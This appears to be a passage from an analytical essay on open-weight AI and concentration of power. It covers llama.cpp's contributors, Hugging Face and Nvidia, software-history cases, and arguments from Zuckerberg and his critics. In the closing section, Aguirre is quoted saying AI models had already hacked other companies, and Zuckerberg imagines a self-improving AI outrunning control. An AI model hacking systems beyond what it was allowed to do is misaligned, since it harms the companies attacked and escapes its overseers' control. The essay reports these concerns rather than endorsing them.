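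K3 is faster than its size suggests because most of its weights are divided into 896 blocks, called "experts", and it uses only 16 of them for each token. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's technical description of the model, reports that 104 billion parameters are in use at any moment. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory to keep that speed. If they don't fit, the computer has to fetch the missing ones from disk, which is much slower.

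Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators for full quality, but a user reported on the company's Hugging Face page that K3 ran on 16 Nvidia H200 accelerators in two servers. It produced 16.8 tokens a second for one request and 147 a second in total for 54 requests at once. The total was higher partly because the accelerators can read a set of weights once and use it for several requests.

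At $3 an hour each, 16 accelerators cost $48 an hour. One person who kept them busy all day would pay about $790 per million tokens, and 54 people sharing them would pay about $91. Moonshot charged $15. The user expected newer chips to be much faster, and throughput was still rising at 54 requests, so a well-tuned system would come closer to Moonshot's price. Even so, a firm with a few dozen employees is very unlikely to match a host's price for K3.

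Some firms will pay more to keep their data on their own machines. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems, it decided to process sensitive data only on its own infrastructure. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said only open models made this possible, according to the Chinese news site 千龙网's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”* (2026). The company used a version of a Chinese model that Nvidia had adapted and redistributed.

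### Who writes llama.cpp

Lee and colleagues studied whether running models locally also spreads control over the technology. They collected 7,681 merged pull requests (proposed changes that the project accepted) from March 2023 to March 2026. They sorted the changes by the part of the program each altered, and the authors by employer, which they identified from email addresses and GitHub profiles. They then read company announcements, blogs and project discussions to learn why each group took part.

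People contributing as individuals made roughly 65% of the accepted changes in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026, while the combined share from companies and the project's core team grew. Individuals' share can fall even when they contribute more changes. For example, if they made 65 of 100 changes in one quarter and 210 of 700 in a later one, their share would fall from 65% to 30% while their output more than tripled. Employers are also hard to identify, and the researchers could not classify every contributor.

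By March 2026, llama.cpp had 17 backends, sections of code that each let it run on a particular kind of hardware. The backend for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, had the most accepted changes, at about 800. Apple's Metal had about 420, Intel's SYCL 280 and Huawei's CANN 130.

Nvidia's employees wrote little of the CUDA code. The core team and outsiders wrote most of it, and the most active individual was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology working in a personal capacity. These contributors probably chose CUDA because so many users own Nvidia cards. Their work makes those cards more useful at almost no cost to Nvidia, but it also helps its competitors AMD and Moore Threads, a Chinese company, which added thin layers of code that let their own chips use the CUDA backend.

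The case for Nvidia's influence is stronger with Vulkan, a graphics standard that works on many makers' chips. Nvidia's share of the changes to the Vulkan backend rose from almost nothing to about half by 2026. One change added a function that only Nvidia's hardware supports, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for every maker's chips could follow. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that Nvidia is steering an open alternative towards its own products. They may be right, but faster code for Nvidia cards doesn't slow down AMD cards, and they did not test whether Vulkan got worse for anyone else.

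The hardware used for local computing is still more varied than the hardware in data centres, where Nvidia takes 80–90% of AI accelerator revenue. Among downloads of ready-made copies of llama.cpp, the version for Nvidia's CUDA accounted for 24.3%, Apple's for 8.7%, Huawei's for 6.3% and AMD's for 5.5%. Download counts are a poor measure of users, but these figures suggest that chipmakers with little data-centre business have customers among people who run models locally.

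A new model design usually needs new code before llama.cpp can run it, but the company that released the typical model contributed none. These companies made only 6.7% of the changes related to models, while llama.cpp's core team made 34.4%. How soon people can run a new model at home therefore depends heavily on a small group of maintainers.

### Hugging Face's position

Gerganov founded ggml.ai in 2023 with money from two investors, but the company had no clear business model. In February 2026 he and the core llama.cpp team joined Hugging Face as full-time employees, and the project kept its permissive MIT licence.

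Hugging Face's engineers had already written the tool that converts models from its site's usual format to GGUF, the format llama.cpp reads. They had also written a function that downloads models directly from the site. The company now employs the people who do much of the work on llama.cpp, as Google does with Chromium. Lee and colleagues think Hugging Face is close to becoming a point everyone has to pass through.

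Hugging Face makes its money from business contracts and managed hosting, so it gains when open models are easy to use and has no obvious reason to close llama.cpp. Willison welcomed the move because the company had taken good care of Transformers, its widely used library of model code. Since then, Transformers has added support for running GGUF files too. In November the llama.cpp team released version 1.0.0, which Bevenius presented as a firmer foundation for local AI in *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026). The team also promised to mark more clearly any changes that could break other developers' applications, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026).

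The study attributed much of Hugging Face's influence to its neutrality. Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD had all invested in it, and it had reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia to avoid having one dominant investor. Nvidia has since announced that it will acquire the whole company. In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the deal as a purchase. The acquisition makes the researchers' concern more serious, because the largest seller of AI chips would employ the people who decide how well llama.cpp supports its competitors' chips.

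### Influence over the project and power over its users

Anyone with llama.cpp and a model's weights on their own disk can keep using the model after disconnecting the computer from the internet. The program needs no account or key and sends no reports to its makers. Even if Hugging Face deleted its copy of K3, a downloaded copy would work as before. A customer of a hosted service loses access if the host closes their account.

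Deleting a model from Hugging Face does affect people who have not downloaded it yet. Stokel-Walker reported that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July, it hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safety filters removed. Deleting those models would make them harder to find but would not affect the copies already on people's machines. Those copies protect a firm from its supplier, but they also prevent anyone from recalling a dangerous model.

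A government could also use the site as a control point. When his interviewer asked about a ban the American government was reportedly planning on access to Chinese models, Delangue opposed it. Chinese models account for 41% of Hugging Face's downloads, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). If the site had to remove them, new users would have to look elsewhere, but copies would not be hard to find, since other companies, including Nvidia, redistribute adapted versions of models such as K3. A law could still make a firm afraid to use the copy it already has.

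The code is even easier to keep. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, holds its own copy of ggml-org's *llama.cpp*. Unsloth forked it to let K3 read images, without waiting for the main project to support that. Maintaining a full fork would be much harder, because the main project accepted about seven changes a day over the three years of the study. Volunteers might not keep up, but AMD, Intel and Huawei have engineers who already know the code. These companies would have a strong motive to maintain a fork if Nvidia neglected their chips. Amazon and Google were in a similar position when they backed Valkey.

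Lee and colleagues conclude that control has shifted to hardware vendors, model distributors and core maintainers. Their data only partly support this, and only if control means influence over what gets built. Accepted changes show who did the work, but not which proposals the maintainers rejected or who settled disagreements. The researchers caution that the counts don't directly measure how many people use the code or its strategic importance.

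The counts don't show whether anyone could cut off llama.cpp's users, which would require seeing what stops working when a company withdraws its cooperation. The study's documents show that the default download leads to Hugging Face, but a user can get the same file elsewhere and load it from disk. On this evidence, Hugging Face and Nvidia can make local AI more or less convenient, but they can't stop it from working for people who already have it.

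Their influence matters more over time. Someone who keeps today's program and model loses nothing, but next year's model may need code that nobody has written for that person's graphics card. Lee and colleagues propose requiring developers of large open models to supply tested code for at least one backend other than CUDA, which would take some of this work off the maintainers. They also want public funding for projects like llama.cpp. The team needed a larger employer because its early investors had given it time to work but no lasting way to pay for maintenance, and public funding would address that problem.

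## What the cases share and how far they carry over to AI

In all six cases, anyone could copy the open part. The copy's value depended on what else people needed in order to use it, and on who sold those things.

| Case | What was open | What stayed closed or scarce | Could users leave? | Did they? | Who set the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux and Apache | The programs and the web's protocols | Windows applications and Microsoft's office protocols | Easily on web servers, with difficulty elsewhere | Many left closed Unix, few left desktop Windows | Many companies and volunteers |
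| Android and Chromium | The basic phone system and the browser engine | The Play Store, Google's services and certification | Phone makers at great cost, browser users easily | Huawei did when forced, few others | Google |
| Cloud computing | Linux, Kubernetes and much other software | Data centres, permission systems and some databases | Yes, usually at a high cost | Fewer than 1% a year | Each cloud company for its own services |
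| Databases sold as services | The database programs, at least in older versions | Data centres and the tools for running a service | Yes, if someone maintained a fork | Many did, often along with their cloud company | The original developers, then also the forks' sponsors |
| Hosted open-weight models | The weights | Training data, accelerators and the best models | Easily from one host to another | Heavy users added open models but kept paying the closed labs | Each model's developer |
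| Models on people's own machines | The weights and llama.cpp | Training data and large amounts of memory | Yes, with models that fit | Downloads don't show how many | Model developers and a small group of maintainers |

Users left a dominant supplier in large numbers when several companies competed to sell everything they needed besides the open software. Firms that gave up closed Unix, for example, could buy Intel machines from many makers. Where one company controlled something essential, as Google did with the Play Store, hardly anyone left, and a more generous licence for the open software would have changed little.

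The developers who wrote most of the code or trained the model usually decided what came next, and being able to switch, even in minutes, didn't give users a say in those decisions.

Chromium fits the first part of this pattern badly. Chrome's users need nothing that only Google sells, and several similar browsers are free, yet Chrome kept its lead. Mitchell Baker, who co-founded Mozilla and led it for more than 25 years as it lost ground to Chrome, offers an explanation in *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026). Google advertised Chrome on its own popular pages, tuned its other products for Chrome and made it the default on Android phones. So competitors lacked a comparable way to reach people, and they could not get one by copying Chromium's code.

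MongoDB's users had the same right to fork as Redis's users, but no large company took up the work. MySQL, an open-source database that Oracle acquired, fared better. Its founders forked it as MariaDB and put the code in a separate foundation. Baker recounts that a company selling MariaDB later struggled and ended up owned by a private equity firm, while the foundation continued work on the code. So a fork's survival can depend on who owns it as well as on how rich its sponsors are.

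Six cases can't establish a general law. Google, Amazon and Microsoft appear in nearly all of them, so the cases are hardly independent. They also leave out the thousands of open projects that nobody used.

### Five readings of the same record

Zuckerberg restated the optimistic reading in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026, relying less on the history of Linux than he had before. He argues that people want incompatible things, so no single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could be good for everyone, however carefully it was designed. In his view, safety has to come from many people and institutions having powerful AI and checking one another. He argues that a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win in court while being in the wrong, but he expects that courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one.

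In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski cites the early internet as a precedent. He argues that it stayed open, though telephone and computer companies had every incentive to close it, because particular people designed protocols that anyone could use without permission. He fears a "permissioned frontier" in AI, where a few labs decide who may do advanced research. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when someone seemed to be using it to train a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski complains that the company thought the decision was its to make.

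Governments can exclude people too. According to Baker, the American government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds in June 2026 and lifted the controls within weeks. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, wrote that this had unnerved governments and companies around the world, and recommended open-source AI to middle-sized powers such as Canada. A firm that already had an open model on its own servers could have kept using it during the suspension. This is the best argument for the optimistic reading, because a working copy that nobody can withdraw makes people safer even if nobody switches suppliers and open models don't win a large market share.

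Mozilla's own history only partly supports the optimists. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* recalls that Microsoft's Internet Explorer once controlled 95% of the browser market, and treats Mozilla's response as a model for AI. Baker calls the story of Firefox, Mozilla's browser, both proof that an open alternative can make a difference and a cautionary tale. Openness helped end Internet Explorer's dominance, but Firefox's share is small today, and the dominant browser that overtook it is also built on open code.

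Taboga expects open weights to shift profits within the industry without reducing the total. He gives four reasons why closed software survived competition from free software. Many customers had no engineers to adapt open code and wanted a finished product with support. Closed-software companies expanded into services around their programs. Cheap components made the whole industry grow. Closed-software companies also learned to sell open software themselves. Like Spolsky, he holds that a company that controls a bottleneck gains when everything around it becomes cheap.

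This reading is the most useful for making predictions because it focuses on chips, data centres and customer relationships. It would also explain why open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue, as Mozilla reported in July. But bottlenecks move, and Taboga himself notes that running models could become a more competitive business if Chinese chipmakers grew large enough. The theory can fit almost any outcome unless the person using it says beforehand which layer will stay scarce.

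Some critics go further and argue that openness makes large companies harder to challenge. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 article by Widder, Whittaker and West for this concern. The labs with the most chips and customers may gain the most from open tests, tools and training methods, even though the people who write them think they are building something shared. The same happened with Linux, where a small efficiency gain is worth far more to a company with two million servers than to one with a hundred.

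Coding agents give closed labs a newer way to benefit from open-source work. When volunteers use a closed lab's agent on an open-source project, they show the lab how they set out a problem, which suggestions they reject and how they track down errors. Tan and colleagues point out that these exchanges are valuable training material. The project gets its code, but no licence obliges the lab to share what it learned.

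Large companies plainly gained from open code. It is much harder to establish whether open code entrenched them, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Closed code would also have favoured companies that could afford to buy or write it. Among the cases, Google used Android to protect its search business, but Microsoft failed to take over the web server. The critics' argument is strongest where a large company both uses the open code and owns something its rivals can't do without.

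Tan and colleagues conclude that governments, universities and non-profits must provide what open weights lack, including the computing power to train and run models and the institutions to maintain them. Their best example is LAION, a non-profit that trained models on public supercomputers in Europe. In January 2026 its CLAP model, which matches sounds to descriptions, had 14 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 6 million for a small version of Llama. CLAP does one specialised job, so its success doesn't mean that public supercomputers can produce a rival to the best language models.

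European governments have had less success with those. Tan and colleagues write that separate projects for separate languages split the available computing power until none had enough for a leading model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million hours of accelerator time, which would cost about $30 million at $3 an hour. But the researchers themselves call the models it has released so far "unremarkable" beside those of Qwen or DeepSeek.

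One objection is that public bodies are slow and that companies learn to capture them, to which the researchers reply with successes such as GPS and the physics laboratory CERN. Another follows from their own point that Meta and similar companies would benefit if the public paid for inference. By Spolsky's reasoning about complements, a subsidy for running models raises demand for whatever remains scarce, so if a public service has to buy Nvidia's chips, part of the subsidy becomes Nvidia's profit.

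Kelkar argues that free software freed developers instead of users, and attributes this to a changing world rather than betrayal. In the early decades of computing, customers who bought a machine often wrote their own programs, so users could exercise the right to change code. Most computer users today can't program. The cases largely support his argument. Open code directly gave web administrators, browser makers and cloud engineers new choices, while phone owners and office workers mostly had to wait for someone else to build them something better.

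AI may let people who can't program modify the software they use. O'Reilly's *Why open source matters for AI* gives the example of Pi, an open-source coding agent. When many users asked its author, Mario Zechner, for an "/exit" command, he refused and told them to ask Pi to add it to their own copies. Someone who has never programmed could do that. If this became common, many more of the people the free-software movement had in mind could use their right to modify software, though most of them would be renting the model that made the changes.

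### What a copy of the weights lacks

An open licence restrains a project's leaders because others could carry on without them. That threat is much weaker with AI models. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new leading model in the billions of dollars. Suppose 50 companies depend on an open database whose developer closes the licence, and they split the $20 million a year it costs to maintain a fork equally. Each pays $400,000 a year. If they depend on an open-weight model instead, and a successor costs $1 billion to train, each pays $20 million and must pay again when that model falls behind.

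Users of open weights have so far avoided this expense because several developers keep releasing competing models. When Meta paused its releases, firms could turn to Qwen or DeepSeek. Competition among a few developers, any of which may stop releasing weights, therefore protects users much more than a credible threat to continue developing the models on their own.

Baker sees another weakness in the right to fork a model. In a collaborative software project, outsiders learn how the program works by helping to write it, so some of them could take over. A company that publishes finished weights gives outsiders no such experience, even if they run the model on their own machines. Baker advises European governments to prepare an exit plan when they adopt such models.

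Unlike weights, software also improves through fixes that its users share. If a programmer fixes a fault in Linux, everyone can have the fix the next day. A company that runs an open-weight model collects its own customers' complaints and corrections, and usually keeps them to itself. Tan and colleagues point out that this feedback ends up scattered among the many hosts, while a closed lab gathers its users' feedback in one place and trains its next model on it. Having many independent users, which helped Linux, can therefore be a handicap for an open model.

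Every use of a model also occupies expensive hardware. A government can give ten million people copies of a free word processor for almost nothing, but giving each of them a million tokens a month, at $3 per million, would cost $360 million a year. Tan and colleagues compare open weights to a library that lets everyone in but is so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a guide, so access depends on who can afford one.

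Faults in weights are also harder to find and repair. If a bank's ordinary program miscalculates a fee, a programmer can trace the error to a line of code and change it. If a model gives customers bad advice about the fee, the error can't be traced to a single line. The bank can train the model further on correct answers, but it then has to check that this hasn't made its other answers worse. Tan and colleagues describe open weights as the "finished artifact", without the training data and decisions that would explain the model's behaviour.

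This difference weakens a common argument for openness. Baker writes that Mozilla answered doubts about the security of open code by letting anyone report faults in Firefox and help fix them. That worked because people could read the code. Open weights still allow far more scrutiny than a closed service. Researchers can examine a model's internal calculations and repeat a test on the same version, whereas outside testers of a closed model often can't verify which version they are testing.

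### Moving between models, and moving with their help

Language models are much easier to swap than operating systems because they have no equivalent of the applications barrier that protected Windows. A new model accepts the same English requests as the old one, though some prompts need adjusting. A rival doesn't have to persuade thousands of companies to write software for its model before customers will try it.

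O'Reilly thinks this matters more than the licence. He says Apache won because other people could add to it without asking, and he recalls that programmers collaborated on Unix in its early years even though AT&T's licence was proprietary. He argues that a market stays open when customers can easily replace one part with a better one. On this view, Konwinski's example of the internet is evidence for public protocols more than for published weights. One of the main protocols in AI, the Model Context Protocol, gives models a standard way to reach tools and data. It came from Anthropic, a closed lab, and an independent foundation now oversees it.

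The harness, the software around a model that controls what the model can access, store and do, could undo some of this freedom. Claude Code is one example. Mozilla reported that changing the harness can affect performance more than changing the model. A firm that leaves a lab's harness may lose its conversation history. Taboga adds that the firm must also set up permissions and connections to other programs again. Baker fears that labs will build the harness into their models, much as Microsoft absorbed categories of products into Windows.

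Labs can also use price to tie their models to their own harnesses. According to Tan and colleagues, using a leading lab's model through an open harness costs several times as much as a subscription to the lab's own product. For example, if the subscription costs $200 a month and the same work through an open harness costs $800, a programmer who chooses the open harness pays $600 more a month, even though the harness itself is free. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* compares this layer to the software in tractors, whose manufacturer kept the keys and left farmers "owners on paper but renters in practice".

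AI is also making it easier to leave older kinds of software. Sumner (2026) recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript code outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He moved about 535,000 lines in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Claude. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code and concluded that the Rust version of Bun was already running on millions of devices. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison had quoted in May, concluded that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly aren't.

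Sumner had unusual advantages. He created Bun, knew it thoroughly, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He disclosed all of this. The task also had a clear standard of success, since the new program had to do what the old one did.

Moving a business involves much besides code. In the earlier example, a firm spent $430,000 to leave Amazon's cloud: $180,000 to move its programs and replace a proprietary database, and $250,000 on work other than rewriting code. If agents cut the $180,000 by nine-tenths, to $18,000, the total would fall to $268,000, and the firm would recover the cost in about two years and three months instead of three years and seven months.

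Even so, Amazon would keep the customer but would have to charge it less. If the firm plans three years ahead, the most Amazon could charge falls from $623,000 a year to about $569,000, which is $31,000 below the current price. That is a bigger effect than free data transfer had in the same example.

Cheaper programming would also help smaller companies maintain forks. A host with 500 customers could not afford a $20 million team, which would have cost $40,000 per customer. At a tenth of the price, the team would cost $4,000 per customer. The host would also pay $6,000 per customer to rent machines, so it would need to charge $10,000, still more than Amazon's $8,000. Agents would have removed most of the cost of the fork, and the host's remaining disadvantage would be mainly that Amazon owns the machines.

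The same tools make it easier to imitate a closed product without its source code. Amazon spent more than two years reimplementing MongoDB's commands, and agents could shorten such a project considerably. Customers would then depend less on open licences to get a substitute. Small software companies would have less protection from large ones, whatever licence they chose.

All this depends on having a good model. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that American export controls had made Fable, the tool Sumner had used, unavailable by the time of the meeting with him. A firm that relies on a closed model to free itself from its other suppliers becomes dependent on the model's supplier.

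### When a lag of months matters

For most customers, the lag of about four months between closed and open models affects little besides the price they pay. It would matter much more if a lab could use a short lead to gain a lasting advantage.

A fixed number of months can hide a growing difference in ability. Mozilla estimated that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks

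2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

times as long. If progress sped up until the length doubled every month, the same lag would mean tasks 2^4.4, or about 21, times as long. Progress hasn't been nearly that fast, and by the same estimates open models were improving faster than closed ones. But people who expect AI to speed up its own development expect something like this.

Zuckerberg, for one, writes in the Meta essay that a self-improving AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. If a lab with 2% of the world's computing power made that discovery alone, it could do about twice as much as everyone else combined (200 units of work against 98). Any lab with more than about 1% could pass the rest of the world this way.

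The lab would keep this advantage only until others made or copied the same discovery. Zuckerberg says that innovations in AI spread within months, but also that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable". When a lab is selling a product, such a lead need not do much harm, since customers who wait get nearly the same thing. With a self-improving system, the outcome depends on what its owner could do in those two months that rivals couldn't later reverse. Nothing comparable happened with Linux or Android, so we can't estimate this from their history.

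Zuckerberg considers it most dangerous if leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Open weights would do little about this danger, because they spread only what a developer has chosen to release, and no licence on one company's model can force another to publish. He hopes that several labs will reach self-improvement at around the same time, and he wants Meta and like-minded companies to own enough computing power to keep up while devoting most of it to people's own goals. This plan is about who should own data centres and would work in much the same way if every model were closed.

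### What the record predicts about each kind of power

The software record is most informative about market power. It suggests that prices for abilities open models already have will fall towards the cost of running those models, while the newest abilities and the scarcest hardware stay profitable. It can't be used to predict whether the whole industry will become more or less concentrated, because mobile operating systems became more concentrated and web servers less, though both had open code.

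The record supports a narrower prediction about control of access. People who hold a copy can keep using it, but a company or government can still cut them off from services, new versions and hardware. Huawei kept Android's code but lost Google's apps and then its supply of advanced chips. The same could happen with open weights. Baker cites a Reuters report that China was considering limits on foreign access to its best models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, foreign firms could keep using the models they already had but would have to get newer ones elsewhere.

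The cases provide the least evidence about political and military power. None of them includes a measure of whether open code made a government easier to resist or an army weaker. Reasoning from markets is risky here because the weaker side in a conflict can lose everything. A browser with a tenth of the users can still be a good business, and its users lose nothing when another browser is more popular.

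Zuckerberg's example of the lawyers has this problem. Judges and rules limit what a stronger side can do in court, but not in an attack on a power station. He argues that if everyone had superhuman skill at computer security, people would repair their systems and make them all safer. Chromium offers some support for this, since one repair can protect every browser built on it. But an attacker needs only one serious fault that a defender has left unrepaired, and many organisations are slow to install repairs. He is more cautious about biological weapons, and admits that there are few precedents.

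He also expects police and armies to stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power and so get more intelligence "from the same models". That is plausible, but it means equal access to weights doesn't make people equally powerful. Large companies and governments would have the same advantage over ordinary citizens, whom the essay promises to strengthen. Meta plans to auction extra computing power, which lets rich customers outbid poor ones, though it also promises everyone a free version.

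Chan and Ortutay (2026) report two different objections in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to pause advanced AI, asked how Meta could expect to control something far smarter than people when AI models, including its own, had already hacked other companies. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. The software record supports Lane's concern, since billions of people use Android and Google still decides how it develops. The record offers no evidence on Aguirre's concern, because no earlier open-source program could act on its own.

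Zuckerberg doesn't rely on openness alone to balance the power of states either. He proposes that labs give the American government unfinished versions of new models and perhaps early access to advanced systems. He also wants the United States to keep its chip export restrictions, which he says have slowed foreign labs.
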